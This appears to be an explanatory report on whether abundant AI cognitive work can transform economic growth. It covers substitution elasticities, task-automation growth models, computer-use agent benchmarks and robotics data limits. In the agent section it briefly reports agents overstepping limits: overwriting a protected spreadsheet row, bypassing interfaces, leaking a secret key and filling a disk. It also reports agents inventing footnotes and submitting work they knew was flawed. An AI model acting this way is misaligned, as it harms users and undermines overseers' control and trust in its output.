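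They also look at computing, another input that became extremely cheap. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it got cheaper. The share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to about 3%. Jones and Tonetti's model predicts this fall for σ below 1. The earlier rise also fits the model if firms were giving computers new tasks faster than computing was getting cheaper.

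Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. By a rough calculation with the formula, output would have risen about ten thousand times if σ between computing and everything else had been 2 and computers had earned just 1% of income to begin with. In fact, US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

That history is strong evidence that a very cheap input need not transform an economy, but it is weaker evidence about whether physical work would limit the gains from AI. In Jones's example of what held computers back, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. That decision is also cognitive work, so an AI system that could do all cognitive work would remove this weak link, which earlier computers could not do.

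Studies that compare kinds of workers match the question most closely. Korinek and colleagues take their σ of 0.5 from earlier work that traces back to a 2019 estimate by the economist Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates are above 1, including some that also compare occupations. So the most relevant evidence falls on both sides of 1, the value that separates a limited gain from an unlimited one. Estimates from production data favour a value below 1. The weakest evidence is Barnett's reading of the pandemic, which is the main support for a value as high as 10.

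### Why substitution could get harder

Even a reliable estimate of σ would describe only today's economy. Economists measure how firms and consumers respond to modest changes, and Epoch AI's formula assumes they would respond the same way to a thousandfold change. A reply to Barnett shows how that assumption can fail.

The reply splits the economy into an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, which use cognitive and physical work in different proportions. Within each firm the two kinds of work are strong complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. But consumers switch readily between the firms. When cognitive work gets a little cheaper, accounting gets cheaper relative to bricklaying and people buy more of it. Across the whole economy, cognitive work then appears to replace physical work very easily, with a σ close to 10.

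As cognitive work becomes cheaper still, it shrinks to a tiny part of both firms' costs, and nearly all their spending goes on physical work. Making cognitive work cheaper again then barely changes their prices, so consumers have less reason to switch. The economy's σ falls, eventually below 1, although neither the firms nor consumers' tastes have changed.

How far output can rise before that happens depends on how much physical work the accountants need. In one version, physical work makes up only 1% of their costs. Almost all the physical workers end up in the accounting firm, which needs little of their labour for each unit of output, and output grows about fiftyfold. In another version, physical work makes up a quarter of the accountants' costs, and output stalls at about 2.3 times its starting level. The limit is this low because physical work starts out as 66% of all costs. Even if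 all of it moved to a firm where it makes up 25% of costs, output could rise to at most 0.66/0.25, or about 2.6 times its starting level.

In both versions σ starts near 10 and cognitive work starts at 34% of income, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, so no one could tell them apart using data from before the change. The numbers were picked to show what is possible, not to forecast, and an economy of accountants and bricklayers leaves out most of what people buy. A better guide would be how much on-site work the most computer-based industries need. For example, banks need cash machines and guards, and software companies need data centres and the electricians who work on them.

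The reply also gives a reason to expect a larger gain, since remote tasks probably earn more than Epoch AI assumes. With Dingel and Neiman's figures, cognitive work would make up 46% of wages and 37% of jobs. At σ = 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would then raise output to about 1.9 times its starting level if no displaced workers moved, 2.4 times if half did and 2.9 times if all did.

All these calculations assume that people keep doing the physical work. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once machines can do those tasks too, because physical work can then expand along with cognitive work instead of limiting output. In the formula, if N and R both grew a hundredfold, output would too, whatever the value of σ. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labour around the end of the decade, and thinks this forecast accounts for nearly all of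 the disagreement with Jones about growth.

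## What happens to growth over time if physical work lags?

When abundant cognitive work raises output by a fixed amount, the economy grows faster only while the gain is arriving. Suppose output would grow 2% a year without AI, and AI adds 50% on top, which is the ceiling at σ = 0.5 if displaced workers stay idle. Growth averages about 6% a year if the extra 50% arrives over ten years, and just under 5% if it takes fifteen. Growth then returns to 2%, unless machines have begun to speed up physical work as well. At σ = 0.3 the ceiling is 19%, and growth averages less than 4% a year even if the gain arrives over ten years.

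In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect a similar pace. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI's abilities, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

### When people keep the physical work

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Körding and Marinescu, 2025) has the fullest model of an economy in which only cognitive work speeds up. Its physical sector combines workers with buildings and machinery. Its intelligence sector divides cognitive tasks between workers and AI capital, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. The usual two-input formula combines the output of the two sectors, with a weight τ on physical output. Körding and Marinescu set σ at 0.6, which makes the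 sectors complements. Workers move freely between sectors until pay is the same in both.

Returns to AI flatten because each addition to cognitive output is combined with the same amount of physical output. Under the model's baseline settings, output is about 4.4 when AI does every cognitive task and AI capital is 9 units. Ten times as much AI capital raises output to 9.6, a further tenfold increase raises it to 12.6, and another raises it to 13.6, near the ceiling of 13.9. Returns also diminish slightly within the intelligence sector, where doubling AI capital raises cognitive output by 92% instead of 100%.

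As AI leaves people fewer cognitive tasks to share, each extra person in the intelligence sector adds less, so workers move into physical jobs. But the baseline holds the stock of machinery and buildings fixed, which limits how much those workers can add. For example, a restaurant that hires former accountants without buying more stoves won't serve many more meals.

Automation therefore pushes wages in both directions. Cheap cognitive output makes physical workers more valuable, but newcomers to physical work make them less scarce. In the baseline, wages rise whenever output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce. Automating the first quarter of cognitive tasks multiplies output by 3.7 and the physical workforce by 3.1, so wages rise by about a third. Automating the rest raises output by a further 56% but the physical workforce by 78%, so wages fall almost to where they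 started.

That run holds AI capital fixed as AI takes over more tasks. Körding and Marinescu also let AI capital grow while AI takes over all cognitive tasks in five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. The growing supply of cognitive output raises the value of physical work by more than the workers moving into physical jobs reduce it, until extra cognitive output adds almost nothing. If AI capital doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. In another run, which keeps the two-year doubling but makes the sectors substitutes (σ = 1.33), wages fall, recover after full automation, and can then grow without limit.

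Output can grow very fast before it nears a ceiling. If AI capital starts at its baseline level and doubles every six months, the model's output rises about eighteenfold in five years and then almost stops growing.

That figure depends heavily on τ = 0.2 and the weight on machinery within the physical sector, which Körding and Marinescu chose "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". The ceiling on output is about 8 times the level before automation when τ is 0.35, 18 times when it is 0.2 and nearly 50 times when it is 0.1. If τ is 0.35, wages never fall. Other settings come from data. The 30% of workers in physical jobs comes from a US survey of how many people need to use their feet or legs at work. The σ of 0.6 comes from studies of how easily manufacturers swap machines for workers, because nobody has measured σ between these two sectors.

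The baseline also fits the present badly. Körding and Marinescu suggest that computers had automated roughly 14% of cognitive tasks by 2018. At that level, their equations put nearly half of all workers in physical jobs, well above the 30% in the survey. So the model explains why wages could rise and then fall, but it gives little guidance on when or by how much. In *Intelligence saturation*, a plain-language essay on the model, Körding says that the hump in wages "isn't a prediction".

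The model also assumes that firms cannot profitably replace physical workers with machines. Körding and Marinescu defend this by comparing prices. The price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, whereas the average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. A reader of Körding's essay objected that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case better AI would speed up their progress too.

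Körding and Marinescu's paper has a partial answer. If robots take over some physical tasks, the two sectors can represent work that only people do and work that machines do, and the equations still hold. But the ceiling then rises each time a task moves from people to machines, and the model has no equation for how often that happens.

### When machines reach the hard tasks last

Jones and Tonetti model how tasks move from people to machines. In their simulations, each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, so machines take over the easy tasks first and the hard ones later. Part of the economy's output pays for research, which produces ideas that let machines take over more tasks, and this raises output again. The model has no separate physical sector, and it treats rewiring a house as one of the harder tasks.

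Jones and Tonetti fit their model to US history. They used ChatGPT to estimate, from lists of tasks in each industry, that machines performed 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then, because better machines would have helped with too few tasks. They also estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

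These two gaps lead to very different growth in their March 2026 draft, both with σ at 0.3. If AI follows past patterns, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than at a steady 2%. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040.

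Jones and Tonetti treat these as two extremes, and they have revised the numbers several times. The January draft put income in 2060 at 19% above trend, and the March draft puts it at 13%. In slides from May, Jones called the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raised its growth rate in 2040 to 13%. In November the National Bureau of Economic Research published *Past Automation and Future AI* as a working paper.

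The estimates from ChatGPT are the weakest part of the fit. In the March draft, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the lower bound on the estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The same rate governs how strongly growth feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number called Φ. In the long run, each 1% of growth in total output pays for enough research and equipment to raise output per person by Φ%. If the population grows at rate n, growth per person settles at

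g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, growth never settles and keeps accelerating. Their rough formula for it is

Φ ≈ [0.5 + x/(1−σ)] / 3

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's own productivity and 3 is the starting growth rate of total output. A lower σ means a lower Φ, which is how weak links slow the feedback.

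At the computer industry's pace, Φ is about 2 and growth explodes. Based on past patterns, the full model gives a Φ of 0.95. If the population grows 1% a year, growth per person then settles at 19% a year, but only after many decades. Halving x in the rough formula cuts Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to about 1.3% a year, so an error of that size in ChatGPT's estimates would make the difference between an industrial revolution and a slowdown.

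### What the last few tasks decide

Even once x is settled, long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually automate every task. Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three assumptions about the hardest tasks.

| How far automation goes | Share of income earned by machines | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task by some date | Rises to 100% | Accelerates without limit |
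| People always keep 3% of tasks | Falls towards zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36% | About 19% a year on past patterns; accelerates without limit at the computer industry's pace |

The middle row shows the strictest version of the critics' case. Machines become so good at 97% of tasks that their work costs almost nothing, and growth is limited only by how fast people improve at the other 3%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people might keep for decades include night care for a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class, all of which are physical.

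If AI follows past patterns, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In all of them, growth rises slowly as machines take over more tasks, and the paths diverge only when the last few tasks start to matter. Steady growth over the coming decades would therefore not show that some physical tasks will always need people.

The faster scenario separates much sooner. In the model, income per person becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model includes nothing else, such as limits on energy or raw materials, that would slow growth.

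*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a theoretical paper on physical bottlenecks, gives two reasons why people might always keep some tasks. If computing power eventually stops growing, people can keep a task simply because automating it would take too much computing. If computing power grows without limit, there will eventually be enough to automate any task that needs a finite amount, so the paper's result requires at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing could automate. For example, if a robot electrician needed a very large but finite amount of computing, unlimited growth would mean that people kept doing electrical wiring for longer, but not forever.

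Bottlenecks do not necessarily hold growth down, even before every task is automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

### Replies from people who expect faster growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. Dominic Coey (2026) disputes this assumption in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, because he expects strong incentives to push research towards whichever tasks are holding output back. Jones supports this point in his own slides, where he notes that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. If a shortage of electricians limited the whole economy, a robot that could wire a socket would be very valuable, but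 in the model that value would attract no extra research into wiring.

However, the same incentive existed between 1950 and 2023. Builders, farmers and hospitals were willing to pay for machines that replaced expensive workers, and the 1.7% a year includes the gains from the machines inventors managed to sell them. For growth to be faster than in the simulation, AI would have to make research on hard tasks more successful as well as better rewarded.

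Coey thinks it might, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work. The model's parameter φ describes how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Jones and Tonetti set it at −2, meaning that each discovery makes the next one considerably harder. Raising φ to −1, with everything else unchanged, would lift Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to eventually become explosive if past patterns continue. Coey doesn't estimate how far AI will move φ, and admits that suggesting extensions to a model is far easier than building them.

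Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment rather than with population. They would relieve the labour shortage in accounting or programming, but wiring a socket would still require a robot or a person.

Coey was responding on 11 March to the January draft's forecast that AI would add only 4% to output by 2040. In the faster scenario of the 29 March draft, income in 2040 is about 2.4 times as high as the old trend, so the two sides disagree partly because they quote different simulations.

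A blogger who replied to Jones accepts more of the model but disputes its timetable. The blogger expects robots to be able to do general physical labour by around 2030. σ would then no longer limit growth, which would be at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation, though other weak links, such as energy, would remain. The blogger argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show what general-purpose AI can do. The blogger also expects METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete to carry over to physical work. This is the weakest step in the argument, because METR's tasks are largely software.

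Jones agrees that growth takes off once machines have removed nearly all the weak links, but he writes in the abstract of his essay that this requirement "delays the large gains". The two sides differ over how long the delay will last, and Jones and Tonetti's figures give a wide range. People performed about 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remainder every year, the human share would fall to 3% in about 2130. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2% a year, it would reach 3% in about 2067. In the simulations, automation happens faster than this because it speeds up as ideas accumulate.

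To reach 3% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 26% of the remaining tasks every year, fifteen times the historical rate. Changing σ would not alter any of these dates, but it would change how much the economy gains from cheap cognitive work before the physical tasks are automated. A fifteenfold jump has no precedent in the data, but those data mostly describe machines built for one job, such as combine harvesters and spot-welders. A robot that could learn any manual job would take over many tasks at once.

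## How well do AI agents operate computers and software tools?

Estimates of how much abundant cognitive work would add to output assume that AI can do this work from start to finish, including finding the files, entering the figures in the right program and sending the result to the right person. Tests of computer-use agents show how well this assumption holds for work that doesn't require a robot.

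### The agent loop

An agent starts with a goal, such as submitting an expense claim, and a view of the computer. The view is usually a screenshot, sometimes with a text outline of the buttons and boxes on the page. A model chooses an action, and ordinary software carries it out. The agent then takes a new screenshot, checks what changed and chooses the next action. It stops when it judges the task finished or reaches a limit on steps.

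OSWorld, a leading test of computer use, evaluates this loop. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task comes with a written instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer with the relevant files and windows already open. When the agent stops, a script checks the machine and passes the agent only if the result is right.

### One expense claim, three routes

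An agent can work through the screen, the command line or a programming interface (API), which is a set of requests that one program accepts from another. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a harder successor to the OSWorld benchmark, tests agents on longer office tasks. In one task, the agent has to claim travel costs through an old company portal. It reads the expenses policy, matches receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, finds the employee's details in an earlier report and submits the claim. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim.

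On the screen, the agent works as an employee would, clicking on a box, typing an amount and looking again. This works with any program that a person can use, including a portal that wasn't designed for automation. But it is slow, because the model has to look at the screen every few actions. The screen can also change after the model looks but before it clicks. In another of XLANG Lab's tasks, a pop-up on a travel site keeps moving, and the agent clicks where the close button used to be.

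On the command line, the agent can write a short script that reads every receipt and adds up the amounts, which would take dozens of clicks on screen. If the portal has no command for submitting a claim, the agent has to go back to the screen or change the data behind the page. Changing the data this way can skip the form's checks. In a purchase-order task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

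With an API, a single request could include the amount, the account code and the receipts, and the portal would return a confirmation or an error. This is the fastest and least error-prone route, but it works only if the portal's owner has built an API and given the agent access. None of the routes determines the correct amount to claim, so an agent that never reopens the inbox will submit the old amount whether it clicks through the form or sends one request.

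XLANG Lab's results give a rough idea of the trade-off between working through code and working through the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those and the screen. GPT-5.5 wrote a quarter as much text per task and cost about $26, compared with $34 for Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 finished 18% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 13%. The models differ in other ways, so how they worked may explain only part of the gap.

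### Scores on short and long tasks

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. They typically take a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. People completed 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news. GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026) reports that Claude's score rose from 14.9% in 2024 to 72.5% in early 2026. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using the screen alone, and the best system at 90.2%. Those results come from a version of the test with more than 300 faults fixed, so people might also score higher than 72.4% on it.

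OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab rebuilt 31 websites, including ones for email, banking and team chat. Messages arrive partway through some tasks, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions. Two people completed each task to confirm it was possible, so the human baseline is the time they needed, not a success rate. Agents earn marks at about 27 checkpoints per task, and a strict score counts only fully completed tasks.

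In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 54.8% of the marks, but it finished only 20.6% of the tasks. XLANG Lab found that agents failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it, and rarely because they couldn't click or write code. No model finished any of the tasks that take a person more than about 2 hours and 45 minutes. Agents often struggled with tasks that people found easy, especially those that involved moving screens or checking a video by eye.

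Scores rose quickly over the next few months. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model earned 72.6% of the marks on the tasks that work without internet access and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev, which tracks scores on such tests, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% of the marks and 41.7% of tasks finished, although Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the marking. An agent from Simular earned 73.0% of the marks but finished only 28% of the tasks. Agents with similar marks can therefore finish very different numbers of tasks.

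Simular's agent cost $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished task. In June, Opus 4.8 had cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per finished task.

On the web, agents do best at looking things up. GPT-6 Astra answered 91.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online. gentic.news counts three models that beat people on WebVoyager, which has agents carry out tasks on websites. WebArena, an older test, uses rebuilt copies of everyday websites, and XLANG Lab considers most of its tasks short and narrow.

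Scores are lower when agents have to produce professional work. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields. Agents do the tasks in real Windows and Linux software, using both the screen and the command line, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. Only about a third of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so the score reflects skill with code and files as well as the screen.

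### What the tests leave out

Real websites change their layout and block visitors that look automated. XLANG Lab rebuilt the websites in its test to avoid both problems, so that people could compare scores from different months. This makes the test fairer than the live web, but also easier.

Agents in tests also start on a prepared machine, whereas a business must decide whether to trust an agent with its bank password. OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra switched off for its large business customers until an administrator enabled it, and its safety checks sometimes pause a task until the user has reviewed the next action.

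Mistakes on a test machine are also harmless, but some mistakes in real work, such as sending a faulty newsletter, can't be undone. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member described asking agents in February to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent that version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

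Some of the damage goes unnoticed. XLANG Lab found that one agent uploaded a project containing a secret access key, and another filled almost all of a computer's remaining disk space with audio files. Agents also often worked around obstacles. In about a third of runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the user interface, for example by pulling data directly from the browser.

Later models make fewer harmful mistakes. When OpenAI tested agents on tasks chosen to provoke such mistakes, GPT-6 Astra made them 2.4% of the time, compared with 22% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

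### What a 27-hour time horizon means

An agent's time horizon is METR's term for the length of the tasks it can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR observed that agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. Their time horizon was then about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

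METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success falls to one half. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long each one takes. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.

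A 27-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. When METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks close to its horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who doesn't know which kind of task an agent is facing still has to check the result.

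METR's human times are for people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project would be faster, so a task that METR rates at 27 hours may take that employee much less time. METR has often had to estimate the human time for the longest tasks. In the task set it began using in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

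ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if the estimates of how long tasks take humans were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time would barely change, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

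These are largely software tasks, and according to Epoch AI, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that agents do by looking at a screen. At those ratios, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 40 minutes. Fable 5.1's result on OSWorld 2.0 suggests a smaller gap, because an agent that finishes 42% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours probably has a horizon closer to an hour, though that is still far less than a day.

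Work without a clear answer is even harder for AI models. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without help, the tasks that the company's own researchers delegate to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the rise. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026)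 reports that success also varied by type of work. Agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates based on METR's method are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam inferred the METR figures from a different index of AI ability, and because researchers may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But success rates within OpenAI doubled in seven months, so agents are also improving quickly on real work, from a lower starting point.

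### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates compound. If one mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Success per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 61% | 22% |
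| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

Errors add up over longer tasks, which helps explain how agents can pass most of OSWorld but fail most of OSWorld 2.0. In June the leading agents scored about 83% on the original test, with about 30 steps per task, which implies they got 99.4% of steps right. At that rate, they would finish 14% of 318-step tasks. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0 when it acted one step at a time, and it finished 13.9% of tasks.

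The match is partly luck. Opus 4.8 needed only 190 steps, so by the same calculation it should have finished about 32% of the tasks, but it finished 18.5%. The longer tasks must also contain steps harder than any in the original test, such as working out that an email has changed the budget.

The formula also assumes that agents never correct a mistake. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps completes 100 steps 37% of the time if it repairs no errors, 61% if it notices and repairs half of them, and 90% if it repairs nine out of ten. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in errors. In XLANG Lab's runs, however, agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes, and they sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

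Error correction probably also explains how an agent can complete a 27-hour programming task, which is likely to take many hundreds of steps. When code is wrong, a test fails, and the agent can read the error message and try again. It can also start over. If it succeeds 37% of the time and can tell when it has failed, three attempts give it about a 75% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts don't help with tasks it always fails.

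An agent can't correct every mistake, because some steps, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone. If 10 steps in a 100-step task are like this, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete the task only about 90% of the time, even if it corrects every other mistake. An expense claim has only one such step, the submission, but submitting the claim also makes any earlier error in it permanent, such as a wrong amount. Asking a person to approve the final step would catch some of these errors, but the work would then have to wait for that person.

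### How much of the problem remains

Agents can now operate most ordinary software about as well as people can, at least for a few minutes at a time, which they could not do in 2024. The remaining difficulties are reliability on long tasks whose results are hard to check, and getting the access and trust an agent needs to act alone.

That difficulty matters to the growth models because people have to check agents' work and redo what they get wrong. Suppose an expense claim takes an employee 96 minutes, the median time for a task in OSWorld 2.0, and checking an agent's version takes 10 minutes. If the agent gets 42% of claims right and the employee redoes the rest from scratch, the average claim still takes the employee about 66 minutes. At 90% it takes about 20 minutes, and at 99% about 11. Raising the agent's accuracy further would save less than a minute per claim, because the employee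 would already be spending nearly all of the time checking.

The real saving at 42% could be larger, because agents earn most of the marks even on tasks they don't finish, and correcting a claim is often quicker than starting again. It could also be smaller if the employee misses errors. Either way, as long as someone spends 10 minutes on each expense claim, cheap AI would multiply the number a company can process by less than ten. In this example, human attention limits output even though the whole job takes place on a computer. The models that treat cognitive work as unlimited leave out this limit, which could delay the gains they predict even before physical work becomes the constraint.

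## Why is physical work harder for AI, and how fast are robots learning it?

A programming agent can undo most of its mistakes by editing the code and running it again, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage. Robots also have far less training data than language models do, but they have improved quickly since 2024. By late 2026, they could do a few simple jobs almost without failure after practice, and could finish household chores a little over half the time in homes they had never entered.

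### Moravec's paradox as a forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but had nothing like a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless and are hard to reproduce. Abstract reasoning feels hard mainly because human brains have had little time to adapt to it.

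The paradox still describes AI's abilities well. An AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture before any robot could reliably tidy a living room. But the paradox is less useful as a forecast, because older skills are not always harder to copy. Walking is a much older skill than folding towels, yet robots learned to walk and do backflips first, partly because they can practise these movements in simulation, as Ken Goldberg explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). Small children also recognise words and objects without effort, and computers have done both well for years.

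Moravec's paradox highlights the surprising cases and leaves out the rest. Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years, so a task isn't hard for a machine just because it is physical. The paradox also doesn't predict when robots will catch up with people, and it would hold whether they did so in 2030 or 2070.

Korinek and Suh's growth model assumes that computing power limits automation, so machines take over physical tasks once chips are cheap enough. Goldberg, who teaches at Berkeley, instead blames a shortage of data. There are huge quantities of recorded text, sound and images, but far fewer records of robots handling objects. Rodney Brooks goes further in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, arguing that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. If either of them is right, cheaper chips won't be enough to produce a robot electrician,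 and its arrival will depend on how fast companies can record physical skill.

### What a robot has to cope with

A language model can spend a minute on a maths question while the question stays the same, but a robot pouring coffee has to keep moving while its model computes. Most of the robots at Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, receive a new command 50 times a second. If the model takes too long, the arm acts on an old picture of the scene. Moving faster also changes the task, because friction behaves differently and camera images blur.

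Making contact with objects is harder for robots than moving through empty space. When a gripper closes on an object, the result depends on small changes in shape and on friction from microscopic bumps, which engineers struggle to measure or simulate. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Objects also vary. A towel can crumple in countless ways, whereas a wooden block can land on only one of six sides, and every home has different things in different places. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation, which means doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, as a bigger challenge than agility.

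Finally, mistakes break things and can hurt people. Even a helpful habit can do damage. The robotics company Generalist found that its model had learned, without being taught, to shake a bag to settle an object inside. The same motion would break eggs.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Most recent progress has come from vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Physical Intelligence. Its larger part, with about 4 billion parameters, began as an ordinary vision-language model trained on pictures and text, so it could recognise a mug before it had controlled an arm.

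The model receives the instruction, the angles of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with frames from the previous few seconds. A smaller network with 860 million parameters then plans the movement. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 small steps, which cover one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps while the model plans again from newer images. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that the model would learn to move the robot smoothly despite the time it takes to plan.

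For longer jobs, another model splits an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller ones, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later, drawing a new picture at least every four seconds. The picture can show how to grip the fridge handle, a detail missing from the instruction.

The model learns mainly by imitation, predicting the movement that follows a given moment in a recording. It would normally learn to copy clumsy attempts too, so developers have tended to use only good examples. Ai and colleagues instead labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask for a score of 5 and no mistakes. With these labels, π0.7 could learn from both failed and good attempts. It did worse on every task in the comparison when they removed either the labels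 or the recordings of earlier models at work.

### The data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of data from remotely operated robots he knew of in August 2025 covered about one year. He calculates that at that rate of collection, a robot would need 100,000 years to have as much data as ChatGPT.

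Developers have several ways to collect more, and each has a different weakness.

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation, in which a person steers the robot | Video matched to the exact position of every motor | Slow, and the operator feels little of what the robot touches |
| Internet video of people | About 35,000 years of footage on YouTube alone | Flat video doesn't show precisely how fingers move in three dimensions |
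| Wearable devices | People's own movements, at normal speed | A human hand differs from a robot's |
| Simulation | As much practice as computing allows | Small errors in friction and contact make robots fail with real objects |
| Practice on the robot | Successes and failures on the actual machine | The robot must already be good enough to use |

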